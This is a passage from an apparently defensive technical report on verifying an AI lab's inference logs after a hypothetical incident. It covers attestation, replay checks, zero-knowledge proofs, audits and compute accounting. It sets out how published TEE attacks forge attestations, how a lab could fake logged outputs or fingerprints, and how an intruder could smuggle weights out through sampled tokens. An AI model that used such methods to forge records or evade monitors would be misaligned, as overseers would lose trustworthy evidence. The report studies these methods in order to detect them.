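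The HGX B200 and B300 systems can also encrypt the links between GPUs, in groups of up to eight. A model that needs more than one group has to send data between them across a network, and Lab A's own software would have to encrypt that traffic and check the attestation of every server involved. Frontier models are too large for a single TEE, so this is the normal case for the labs that investigators would most want to check.

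Much of an agent's activity remains outside the boundary even if all the accelerators are inside. Lab A's routing software assigns each request to a server. Disks and network equipment handle encrypted data but still reveal its size and timing. Tools act on other people's computers. Gloria Z gives the example of a customer who runs an agent in an attested TEE at Amazon while the agent's prompts go to Anthropic's servers. The customer can prove which agent software ran but not how Anthropic handles the prompts.

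### Private AI services already in use

Several large companies already run AI services in which the user's device checks an attestation, then encrypts the request so that only the attested software can read it. They built these services to reassure users rather than to help investigators.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle requests too demanding for an iPhone on servers with Apple's own chips. An iPhone will send a request only to a server whose software appears in a public log, and Apple releases the software images so that researchers can inspect them. Apple says in its security documents that it left out remote login for administrators and general-purpose logging, and that the servers delete a user's data after answering.

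WhatsApp's Private Processing, which Meta described in 2025, uses AMD's confidential virtual machines and NVIDIA's confidential GPUs for tasks such as summarising messages. Another company relays the requests, so Meta doesn't see the user's network address. Google's Private AI Compute, announced later the same year, runs Gemini models on Google's TPU accelerators, in an environment that Google says its staff can't look into.

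TikTok calls its system Private Verifiable Compute. Sun and Guzzo (2026) write in *Private AI* that its aims include giving nobody privileged access, keeping a user's identity separate from the request and letting outsiders check the attestation. TikTok published the code in December 2025. The system also offers private storage encrypted with a key the user controls, so data may survive the session, but an investigator would need that key to read it.

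After an incident, these services could prove a good deal about their software but almost nothing about what a user did with it. If Lab A had copied Apple's design, it could show which program answered the request at 02:14, but it could not produce the prompt or the reply. A relay like WhatsApp's might also prevent it from identifying the customer. The missing records do limited harm when the service summarises messages, but if an agent can reach a power company's control system, investigators would lack the evidence they need most.

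Gloria Z argues that the same design could support oversight if the attested software had to keep an audit log. The software would record metadata and the computing power used for each request, and regularly add a summary to a tamper-evident log. Safety filters could run inside the TEE and pass suspicious requests to a second private system for a decision. Customers could read the published code to see exactly what the service keeps about them. This seems better than retaining nothing, though Lab A would have to adopt it before the incident.

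### What a valid report leaves open

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show whether the program works properly. For example, an attested copy of SWE-agent would still have left rejected replies out of its records. An investigator therefore needs somebody to review the code, and a reviewer can miss a fault or a well-hidden back door.

The attestation report also doesn't show what input the program received. Even the time often comes from the server outside the TEE, so a record marked 02:14 needs a witness's timestamp to support it. The measured software can also include a component that never runs. For example, requests might bypass a safety filter that is on the disk.

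A more serious gap for an investigator is that Lab A may have run something else at the same time. One virtual machine's report would not reveal a second virtual machine on the same server, running a different model without a recorder. The TEE's isolation makes this worse because neither machine can inspect the other. Gloria Z calculates that a data centre with 10,000 GPUs that secretly diverted 1% of its computing power could, in about 100 days, exceed the training limit in MIRI's proposed treaty. To rule out hidden workloads, investigators need to account for all the hardware, which attestation alone can't do.

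Users may also be wrong about which machine sent the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on the protocol that joins an attestation to an encrypted connection. An attacker can let a user check a genuine server and then divert the user's data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack. WhatsApp's Private Processing was among the affected systems.

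### Attacks on the hardware

All of this assumes that the secrets inside the processor stay protected. Since autumn 2025, researchers have repeatedly shown that someone with access to the server can bypass that protection, often with cheap equipment.

Several of the attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. They exploit a compromise in the design of server chips. SGX on personal computers protected up to 512 megabytes of memory and could detect when someone replaced its contents with older data. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel dropped that check and adopted encryption that always gives the same scrambled result for the same data at the same address. An attacker who watches the memory traffic can therefore recognise repeated values and work out a secret from them.

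Intel describes the first two attacks of 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM. WireTap, by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only read the memory traffic. Battering RAM, by a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, redirected memory addresses to read and change protected data. WireTap extracted the key that an SGX machine uses for attestation. The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that this would let anyone pose as genuine SGX hardware.

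Both attacks worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did the same to current servers with DDR5. They built their equipment for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, while earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any report they liked. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI work without protection, by presenting the report of a GPU in a different computer.

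*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) interferes with DDR5 memory, whereas the attackers in *TEE.fail* only observed memory traffic. The *DDRop* board makes the memory discard selected updates, and the processor keeps using the old data without detecting the error. On Intel TDX, the attackers replaced the measurement of a virtual machine they controlled with that of a legitimate one. The processor then signed the false measurement, so they didn't need to steal a key. Intel recommends a stronger memory protection mode against attacks like Battering RAM, but that mode doesn't prevent this forgery.

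Some attacks on AMD processors need no interposer. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes one that runs entirely in software and succeeds every time. The attack misdirects the processor's memory traffic during start-up, so the table of access rights never receives the correct contents. *Mior*, by some of the same researchers, achieves a similar result in a different way. It succeeded in all 1,000 attempts to read and change a virtual machine's memory, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). In a separate test, the researchers gave a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a harmless one.

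| Attack | Access needed | Equipment | Chips affected | Manufacturer's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Control of the server's software, and physical access to fit a device | Under €50 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
| WireTap (2025) | The same | Up to $1,000 | Intel servers with DDR4 | Intel: outside the protection it offers |
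| TEE.fail (2025) | The same | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Both: out of scope. AMD plans no fix |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the server's software and firmware | None | AMD Zen 5, and probably Zen 3 and 4 | AMD issued firmware updates |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the software and firmware, and one brief visit | $159 in parts | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, with a more limited effect on AMD | Both: outside their threat models |
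| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the software and firmware, and a plug-in device | A graphics card | AMD Zen 5, and possibly Zen 3 and 4 | AMD lists a firmware fix, with the update for server makers due in December |

The cost figures for the first two come from KU Leuven and from Keysight's *DRAM Interposer Attacks on Confidential Computing* (2025).

AMD repairs flaws that an attacker can exploit through software or firmware, because SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a hostile host, but neither AMD nor Intel treats an interposer as a flaw. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) both state that physical attacks are out of scope. Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Servers in use today will therefore remain open to these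 attacks until their owners replace them with a new design.

Software attacks can also do lasting damage. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used only software to extract the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's older EPYC Milan processors. A firmware update can block this attack, but anyone who already has a chip's root secret keeps it.

### When the suspect owns the machine

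Chip makers designed confidential computing for customers who rent servers and don't want the cloud company's staff to read their data. The likely attacker is a dishonest administrator working remotely, and the cloud company guards the building. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are more resistant to physical attacks.

If Lab A owns the data centre, it employs the guards, the technicians who install the memory, and the engineers who control the firmware and the hypervisor. Lab A could open a server during routine maintenance, and nobody outside would know. The *TEE.fail* attack takes three minutes, according to an article quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Lab A wouldn't need to repeat it on every server, because it could use a key from one machine to sign reports about software that never ran on any of them.

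The usual remedy is to check where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of TEEs now accept only chips in known, secure data centres. Intel similarly advises anyone relying on an attestation to find out who controls the machine and how well they protect it. If the suspect controls the machine, this check reveals the problem but doesn't solve it. Lab A could instead put its recorders in another company's data centre, or let a regulator seal the servers and watch them on camera. A cloud company would be a reasonable host unless it had invested in Lab A. Several of the largest cloud companies have invested in AI labs.

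Unlike ordinary users, investigators also have to rely on old reports, which later discoveries can weaken but not strengthen. Suppose Lab A's case happened in March 2026 and the recorder ran on an AMD server. Its report would have looked sound at the time, but Fabricked became public in April. The investigator would then have to ask whether Lab A, or someone who had broken into its systems, already knew of the flaw.

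Attestation reports are also harder to fake if a witness collects them while the machine is running. If Lab A could produce its March reports in April, it might steal a key in April and invent them. It can't do so if a witness sent random challenges throughout March and stored the replies with the recorder's public key. Lab A would have had to prepare the fraud before the power company complained. This doesn't stop a company that planned to deceive from the start, but most companies under investigation probably didn't expect the incident.

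### Regulators and rival states

The case for a domestic regulator relying on TEEs is that cheating would be risky and complicated. Lab A would need several employees to tamper with servers and keep quiet about it, and any of them could report the company or testify against it. The regulator can inspect the machines without notice, prosecute anyone who breaks a seal, and use technology that companies already pay for. Gloria Z points out that an auditor's check is very similar to the one a user's device makes at the start of each session, so a regulator wouldn't have to persuade AI companies to build a separate system.

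The opposing case is that the published attacks have made fraud cheap. An operator needs about $159 in parts and one trusted technician, and the chip makers say they don't protect against such an attack. The designs for DDRop's board are public. A regulator that accepted a valid report as conclusive would be trusting the company's physical security, which is part of what the regulator should be investigating.

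TEEs seem good enough for a domestic regulator as one source of evidence among several. They stop ordinary staff, and agents without control of the host, from forging records. A dishonest company would need a physical or firmware attack to forge them. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably enough for commercial models of low to medium sensitivity. That view is still reasonable after the attacks of 2026, provided that someone other than the operator controls access to the most important servers.

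Rival states have a much weaker basis for trust. A government can order a company to open its servers, and De Meulemeester and colleagues list legally compelled access among the ways an attacker might install their device. The government might also pressure the chip manufacturer. Attestation depends on a few companies, mainly AMD, Intel and NVIDIA, which create or certify the chips' keys. Anyone who can use a manufacturer's certification key can produce valid reports for software that never ran, even without having a chip. All three companies are based in the United States, so a rival that suspected Lab A of working for the American government would be relying on firms under that government's authority.

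Gloria Z accepts that current TEEs are unacceptably vulnerable in this setting, but she considers most of the security flaws fixable. She is more concerned that outsiders can't inspect the hardware. She points to projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, which publish the designs of security chips, and suggests spreading trust across keys from several parties. A chip could also derive its identity from tiny physical irregularities, so that no manufacturer would have to create its key. These ideas would help, but publishing a design doesn't prove that a factory followed it, so the rival state would still have to verify that the chip in Lab A's server matched the design.

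## Checking that a logged output came from the named model

Attestation ties a record to the program that wrote it, but an investigator who doesn't trust Lab A's hardware can also test the record itself. Even if the 02:14 record names model X and has a valid inclusion proof, its text may have come from another model. An engineer could have sent the request to an experimental version with no safety training, while the server copied model X's hash into the record as usual. Someone could also have edited the reply before it was logged.

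Accidental faults can cause the same mismatch. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that stopped its service from choosing the most likely tokens. The bug went unnoticed for weeks, although some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. A log from those weeks could have named the right model but recorded text that the model would probably not have produced if it had run correctly.

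### Running the request again

In a replay, the investigator loads the weights that match the committed hash, enters the logged input, settings and seed, and compares the result with the logged output. If models gave exactly the same result every time, one replay would show whether the logged output came from the named model.

A model generates one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit makes a token more likely. A sampler then picks a token using random numbers produced from a seed, so the same logits and seed always give the same token.

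The logits vary slightly because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and does the same after adding the second 4. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 up to 1,010.

The order in which a GPU adds numbers depends on the GPU's type, its software and how many other requests it is handling. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network, vary even more, because the other requests can affect which parts handle a token. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 80 different outputs, even though the sampler always took the most likely token. The researchers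 who ran the test also showed that special software can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware. If Lab A had used such software in March, an investigator with the same hardware could require an exact match.

Otherwise, the investigator needs a comparison that tolerates small differences. The investigator can feed the whole logged text to the model and check, at each position, which token the model would have chosen given the preceding logged tokens. This works better than generating the reply again, because one changed token in a new reply can alter everything after it. It is also faster, because the model can process all the positions in a single pass.

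### Scoring each token with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each logged token is from the replay's choice. They designed it for a sampler called Gumbel-Max, which the widely used serving program vLLM employs. The sampler gives every token i a total:

z<sub>i</sub> = ℓ<sub>i</sub> + T × g<sub>i</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and g<sub>i</sub> is random noise that the seed determines. The sampler picks the token with the highest total. The score for a logged token is the gap between the highest total in the replay and the logged token's total:

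δ = z<sub>best</sub> − z<sub>logged</sub>

Suppose model X is choosing the next word of a command at temperature 1, and an investigator's replay gives these invented numbers:

| Token | Logit | Noise from the seed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| status | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| open | 4.2 | 1.4 | 5.6 |
| close | 3.1 | 0.2 | 3.3 |

The replay produces "open". If the log also has "open", the score is 0. If it has "status", the score is 0.3, which a rounding difference might occasionally explain. If it has "close", the score is 2.3, which is much harder to explain. The seed leaves Lab A almost no choice about what an honest record can contain. Without it, all three words would look acceptable, because a random sampler could have picked any of them.

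In most of the honest runs, at least about 98% of tokens matched the replay exactly. Where tokens differed, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. The lowest match rate was 95%, for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model running on different serving software.

Samplers normally discard very unlikely tokens before choosing one. If the log contains a token that the replay discarded, that token's score is infinite, and Karvonen and colleagues cap it so that one token can't dominate the average. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the replay discarded about four in 10,000 logged tokens, so a single discarded token in the 02:14 record would not prove that anyone had changed the record.

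The method also requires Lab A to fix the seed before the model replies. If Lab A could choose the seed in April, it could write a harmless reply and search for a seed that fits. It would calculate the logits only once and could then try seeds quickly. In honest runs of Llama 3.1 8B, the average token had a negative log-likelihood of about 0.5, so a typical 20-token reply has a probability of roughly e<sup>−10</sup>. Lab A would have to try about 22,000 seeds to forge such a reply and about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> to forge a typical 100-token reply. Short commands are therefore the easiest to forge. Lab A could rule out this search by calculating each seed from the request's sequence number and a secret key it had already committed to.

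If no seed is available, investigators can measure how improbable the text's tokens are, on average, under model X. This test needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect some changes, including reduced precision. Someone running an altered model can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the model's average matches the genuine one's. When Karvonen and colleagues tried this, the test did little better than guessing, while Token-DiFR still worked.

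### How much text a replay needs

Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They changed one setting at a time and measured how well the average score separated altered runs from honest ones. The table shows results for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, with honest runs from two types of GPU. A value of 0.5 means no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

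| Change | 30 tokens | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored attention data rounded to 8 bits | 0.69 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The method missed the temperature change because normal differences between the GPUs' outputs were about as large as the differences the change caused. When the replay used the same type of GPU and software as the original run, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the change. Lab A should therefore log the hardware and software version used for each request.

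A forger might alter only a few words, and an average score can hide the change. In one test, the sampler picked at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time, instead of using the model's probabilities. The average score did not detect this on the Qwen model. A score that counted only the most extreme tokens perfectly separated altered runs from unaltered ones, but it needed 10,000 tokens.

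These tests all used altered settings of the same model. A completely different model should be easier to detect, but a lightly retrained copy of model X might choose the same token almost everywhere. This possibility would be a serious concern at Lab A, because a little retraining could remove a model's safety training. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) show in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* that the logits would reveal the retraining. They ran three-token sequences through small Llama and Qwen models and added up the differences between the logits. Rounding produced a total of at most 10.9, while a single step of retraining produced at least 471. A log that keeps only tokens lacks most of this information.

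A mismatch can also occur when the output did come from the named model. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues checked five public services offering Llama 3.1 8B. Two of the three that diverged most were using an older prompt format with an older system prompt, which probably explained much of the difference. An investigator who rebuilt the 02:14 prompt from readable text could also get the format wrong, and then wrongly accuse Lab A of substituting another model.

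Many services also use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a way to replay this but haven't tested it. Lab A would have to record, for each token, whether the large model accepted, replaced or added it.

### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

A server can save more evidence by recording some of the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to its logits. TOPLOC, a method from 2025, keeps the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer. The investigator runs the logged text through the model and compares the resulting activations with the recorded ones, which doesn't require a seed.

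Karvonen and colleagues propose a more compact version, Activation-DiFR. Both sides use the same random matrix P to compress thousands of activations, a, into a short list of numbers, f = Pa. This compression roughly preserves distances, so a large gap between the two lists indicates a different calculation. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, two tokens were enough to detect weights rounded to 4 bits, while Token-DiFR needed about 300. Activations are more informative because they differ slightly even when both runs choose the same token. Activation-DiFR also needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy.

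However, a fingerprint shows only that a text is consistent with a model. Suppose the agent's real reply at 02:14 was a command to open a circuit breaker. Lab A could write "read the status page" by hand, run that text through model X and save the activations. The fingerprint would match, although model X never generated those words. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a matching fingerprint proves that someone can reconstruct the activations, not that the model generated the text.

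Researchers developed these methods for commercial disputes, where this weakness matters less. A provider that secretly uses a cheaper model wants to save money, but it would have to run the expensive model anyway to fake the fingerprint. A company covering up an attack would be willing to pay for one extra run, so investigators should ask for the seed as well as the activations.

### Replay as a defence against stolen weights

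Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, use replay to catch an intruder who controls a server running the model. The intruder wants to steal the weights by hiding them in ordinary replies. At each position, the intruder picks among plausible words according to the next bits of the stolen file, and an accomplice posing as a customer decodes them. The defence has three steps:

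1. A separate server, which passes replies to customers, logs every input, output and seed, along with the model and code version.
2. An isolated verification server replays a random selection of the records, which the intruder can't predict.
3. Security staff investigate replies containing too many tokens that an honest run would be unlikely to choose.

To avoid notice, the intruder must use only tokens that the replay would accept. The number of bits the intruder can send at each position is log<sub>2</sub> of the number of acceptable tokens, so one acceptable token carries no information and a choice between two carries one bit. As a rough model, Rinberg and colleagues assume that 2% of positions have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, which gives an average of 0.02 bits per token. A free choice from a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens would carry 17 bits, so the replay would cut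 the intruder's capacity to about 0.1% of that.

They then estimated the limit from replies to 500 prompts taken from real chats, using models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, an intruder could use less than 0.5% of the full capacity without being noticed. They calculate that this limit would lengthen a theft from about a day to over 200 days. They report the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as below 1% in the abstract but as 0.01% in their list of contributions. A service that writes billions of tokens might be able to manage the alarms at 0.01% but not at a rate near 1%.

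The 200-day figure also assumes fairly ordinary prompts. Rinberg and colleagues accept that a determined attacker might find prompts with more uncertain positions, and they leave open how much this would help the attacker.

The design relies on an append-only log, a secret selection of records to replay, and an honest verification server. Lab A could provide all three to guard against an intruder, but when Lab A is itself the suspect, someone else has to choose the records and control the replay.

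### A second run that hides the first

A successful replay shows that the weights, input and seed in a record produce the recorded output, but not that the customer received that output. If another model had sent the 02:14 command, Lab A could have given the same prompt to model X afterwards and logged its reply. The record would pass every replay because model X did write the logged text.

To expose the switch, investigators need a copy of the original reply, or a record of its effects, from someone other than Lab A. The customer might have the reply, and the power company's firewall might have recorded the command. A witnessed hash of the record from 02:15 helps too, because it leaves Lab A less than a minute to make the second run.

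Replay also needs the complete prompt and the weights, which are probably Lab A's most valuable secret. Investigators could run the replay inside Lab A or in a neutral data centre. Some other checks don't need the weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identified models by their answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100", because models differ in which answers they give most often. In trials with 165 models, the test was wrong 7.3% of the time, whether or not the model was the one claimed. But the test identifies the model that a service is running now, so an investigator can't use it in April to find out which model wrote a reply in March.

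### Proofs that need no replay by the investigator

Lab A could keep its weights private by producing a zero-knowledge proof. It would commit to the weights once, then prove for a given record that those weights turn the hidden prompt into the logged output. The investigator would check the proof without running the model.

Researchers have built such proofs for fairly small models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang) reviews several. ZKML took about an hour to prove a result from a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters. zkLLM took under 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters, but its proof covered only one forward pass, which normally produces one new token.

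These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. GPUs round as they go, but these systems need exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so they first convert the model to that form. When two tokens are nearly tied, the converted model may pick a different one from the original. An honest Lab A would then be unable to prove that its model wrote the reply.

#### FlashProve-Next

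Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, tries to prove what the GPU actually calculated. The system works as follows:

1. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule.
2. It serves requests normally, while extra software saves intermediate results.
3. After a reply, it commits to the saved results. A hash that depends on this commitment selects random pieces of the calculation for checking.
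4. The company proves, without revealing the numbers, that each selected piece is correct within an agreed allowance for rounding.

Anyone with the request, the reply and the published commitment can then check the proof on an ordinary processor. The proof shows that the company has a calculation that fits the reply, but not which machine ran it or when. Lab A could therefore run the model again and present a proof of the second run as proof of the first, unless the customer had kept the original reply.

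At the default settings, a company can also get just under half of the calculation wrong, or take just under half of the tokens from elsewhere, and still pass. This is strict enough to catch a company that sends whole requests to a cheaper model, but not someone who changes one command in a long reply. Song says the system doesn't try to prevent small changes to the output. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would increase the number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and the work needed for a proof about 6.6 times.

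Song reports that the rounding allowance never rejected an honest result in about 3.8 million checks across five models. Complete proofs are still far from frontier scale. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds on a GPU at the weaker of two security settings. The tests on a 4-billion-parameter model used a reduced development setting, and those on a 30-billion-parameter model covered only one type of check and left parts of the weights public. Song has not yet finished the mathematical argument that the version of the prover used for these timings produces proofs that reveal nothing beyond what they are meant to. Song is an independent researcher, and all these results are self-reported.

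#### Proving how the company trained the model

Even a perfect proof of the 02:14 reply would not show how Lab A made model X. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a way to prove that a training run followed a declared procedure. Before training, the company publishes one hash:

h = H(H(architecture) || root of the dataset || root of the starting weights)

Both roots come from Merkle trees, so the company can later open a single batch of data or part of the weights. At every training step, the company also commits to six sets of intermediate results in each layer, while a network tap or similar device hashes the traffic between machines.

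An auditor can then challenge a step. The company reloads the weights from that step, reruns the calculation on its GPUs and passes the results to a zero-knowledge virtual machine, a program that can prove it ran other code correctly. The virtual machine checks that the results match the earlier commitments and checks a random sample of the arithmetic, including the GPU's rounding. Sampling limits the proof, which takes a lot of computation, to a few operations.

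This needs training runs that are repeatable to the last bit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that making runs repeatable slowed the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. The complete system doesn't exist yet, but they expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months. They list thirteen unsolved problems.

The first version would also cover only the initial training of dense models, in which every parameter is active for every token. It would leave out mixture-of-experts models, which are common among frontier models, and reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks. If Lab A's model became good at attacking power equipment through reinforcement learning, the proof would not cover the part of its training that investigators most wanted to see.

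| System | What it proves | Measured so far | Not yet shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Committed weights give this output in a whole-number version of the model | One forward pass at 13 billion parameters | A match with the GPU's own arithmetic |
| VeriLoRA | One step of a light form of retraining followed the rules | 13 billion parameters, about 250 seconds | A whole training run |
| FlashProve-Next | More than half of the calculation and of the tokens fit the committed set-up | 0.6 billion parameters, 450 seconds | Complete proofs for large models, and full secrecy for the latest version |
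| The June 2026 training proposal | Sampled steps of a training run followed the declared procedure | The slowdown from repeatable arithmetic at 7 billion parameters | The complete system, which aims at 100 to 1,000 billion parameters |

### What random checks can catch

Nobody is likely to replay or prove all of Lab A's billion daily requests, so auditors have to pick some. Suppose a fraction p of the records are false and an auditor picks one at random. The chance that it is genuine is 1 − p. The chance that k independent picks are all genuine is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>, so the chance of finding at least one false record is:

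1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

If 0.1% of the records are false, which is a million a day, the probability that 3,200 checks find at least one is 1 − 0.999<sup>3,200</sup>, or about 96%. The total number of records hardly affects this probability, so 3,200 checks would work almost equally well on a trillion records if 0.1% of them were false.

Suppose Lab A falsified only the 02:14 record out of a billion. The same 3,200 checks would find it about 0.0003% of the time. If auditors repeated the checks every day for a year and Lab A falsified one record each day, they would have only about a 0.1% chance of catching any. To have a 95% chance of finding a single false record, they would need to check 950 million of the billion.

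The formula assumes that Lab A can't predict which records auditors will pick, so auditors should pick them only after a witness has received the tree head that covers them. FlashProve-Next instead chooses pieces with a hash, so a cheat can keep changing the commitment until the hash selects only correct pieces. Song allows for 2<sup>64</sup> such attempts. If half of the pieces are wrong, the probability that 105 checks all miss them is 2<sup>−105</sup>, so even 2<sup>64</sup> attempts would have only about a 2<sup>−41</sup> chance of succeeding. Song applies 105 checks to each of three groups, for the total of 315.

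The formula also assumes that a check always detects a false record. If replay detects only half of them, auditors need about twice as many checks for the same result. Honest records can also fail. If 1% do, 3,200 checks produce about 32 false alarms even when Lab A has done nothing wrong. Auditors would have to repeat those replays on matching hardware before accusing anyone.

Random audits are therefore a good deterrent against widespread falsification, such as sending a share of all traffic to an undeclared model. For a single incident, investigators have to narrow the search using what they already know. The power company can give them the minute, the network address and the command, which reduces a billion records to the 694,000 from 02:14, and then to the few with a tool call to that address. They can replay all of these, and should also replay other requests from the same account,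 because one short command has too few tokens to give a reliable result. If no record matches the power company's evidence, there is nothing to replay, and they have to find out whether Lab A ran something that it never logged.

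## Accounting for everything a cluster ran

To rule out an unlogged model, Lab A has to show that its cluster ran only the work the lab declared. Most research on this concerns treaties between rival states, because a government that limits its own AI development would want the same assurance about its rivals' data centres.

### Snapshots of the weights

An early proposal came from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a language model of the time). The aim is to detect large training runs that break agreed rules. The operator proves what its chips did, so that little room remains for anything else. The proposal has three parts:

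1. Every AI chip keeps a log. At random moments its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip, pauses the chip, hashes the model weights in its memory and stores the hash where the operator can't change it. If the timing were predictable, the operator could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot.
2. The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and saved copies of the weights. For every hash on a chip, it has to produce the transcript of a run that leads to those weights. A secure procedure then tests the transcript without showing inspectors the data.
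3. Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that the operator can't train on chips that inspectors don't know about.

Inspectors examine a random sample of chips, checking each one's serial number, reading its hashes and looking for signs of tampering. Suppose a rule bans training runs above about 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Lab A owns 100,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips and secretly uses 314 of them for a year to train beyond the limit. If each chip takes a snapshot about every ten days, then by Shavit's formula inspectors who examine about 770 chips a year have a 90% chance of finding one from the secret run. Smaller runs are much harder to find. If the limit were the amount of computation used to train GPT-3, a 2020 model, the secret run would need only ten chips for a year, and inspectors would have to examine about 24,300 for the same chance of finding one.

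The snapshots need firmware that chip makers would have to write and sign, and many older chips lack the security features to enforce it. Data centres also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware can't easily distinguish it from AI work. Shavit therefore accepts that some chips would have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips the operator lets inspectors monitor.

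A dishonest operator might also invent a transcript for training that never happened. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list further tests that could expose a fake transcript, such as checking whether a model has memorized the data it was supposedly trained on last. They note that these methods have had only limited testing.

In the Lab A case, a snapshot could show which model was in a chip's memory at about 02:14, but not what anyone asked the model or what it replied.

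### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting compares the work an operator declares with the work its hardware could have done. The figures below are invented. If Lab A has 100,000 accelerators, it must account for 2.4 million chip-hours on 3 March.

| Use on 3 March | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 1,650,000 |
| Training | 600,000 |
| Researchers' tests | 60,000 |
| Repairs and idle time | 40,000 |
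| Unexplained | 50,000 |
| Total | 2,400,000 |

The unexplained hours are enough to run about 2,080 accelerators for a full day, so an investigator would ask what those hours were used for. But Lab A could easily hide the gap by claiming that its training took 650,000 chip-hours. Investigators therefore need their own estimate of how many chip-hours each declared job should take.

Baker and colleagues propose putting power meters and other sensors near the chips to look for declared jobs that run more slowly than they should, chips that use more electricity than the declared work needs, and physical measurements that don't fit the job. To do this, they would need to predict a job's best possible speed and power use on a given cluster, which they list as an unsolved problem. They expect monitoring from outside the chip to leave significant margins of error even at its best.

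A secret training run would probably be too large to hide within those margins, but a single attack would be small enough. An error of 0.1% would leave 2,400 chip-hours a day unaccounted for at Lab A, which is probably far more than one agent would need to attack a power company. Investigators of the 02:14 command therefore need a record of what left the cluster.

### Hashing the traffic at the edge

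A network tap is a device that copies or hashes the traffic passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. An operator could still run a secret job inside the cluster, but couldn't easily get the results out without leaving evidence.

They call their device the Secure Gateway Device. At Lab A, it could sit just behind the server that removes the internet encryption from incoming requests. The 02:14 request would then pass through these steps:

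1. The request reaches the device as a series of packets, the small units in which networks carry data.
2. The device overwrites parts of the packet labels that a sender could use to hide a message. It also holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing can't carry a message either.
3. It hashes the contents of a fixed number of packets together and sends only the hash to the investigator. Lab A receives a copy of the hash, and both sides record when it arrived.
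4. The request goes on to the model, and the reply leaves through the same device, which treats it the same way.
5. Lab A stores the plaintext, meaning the readable traffic, and notes which requests and replies went into which hash.
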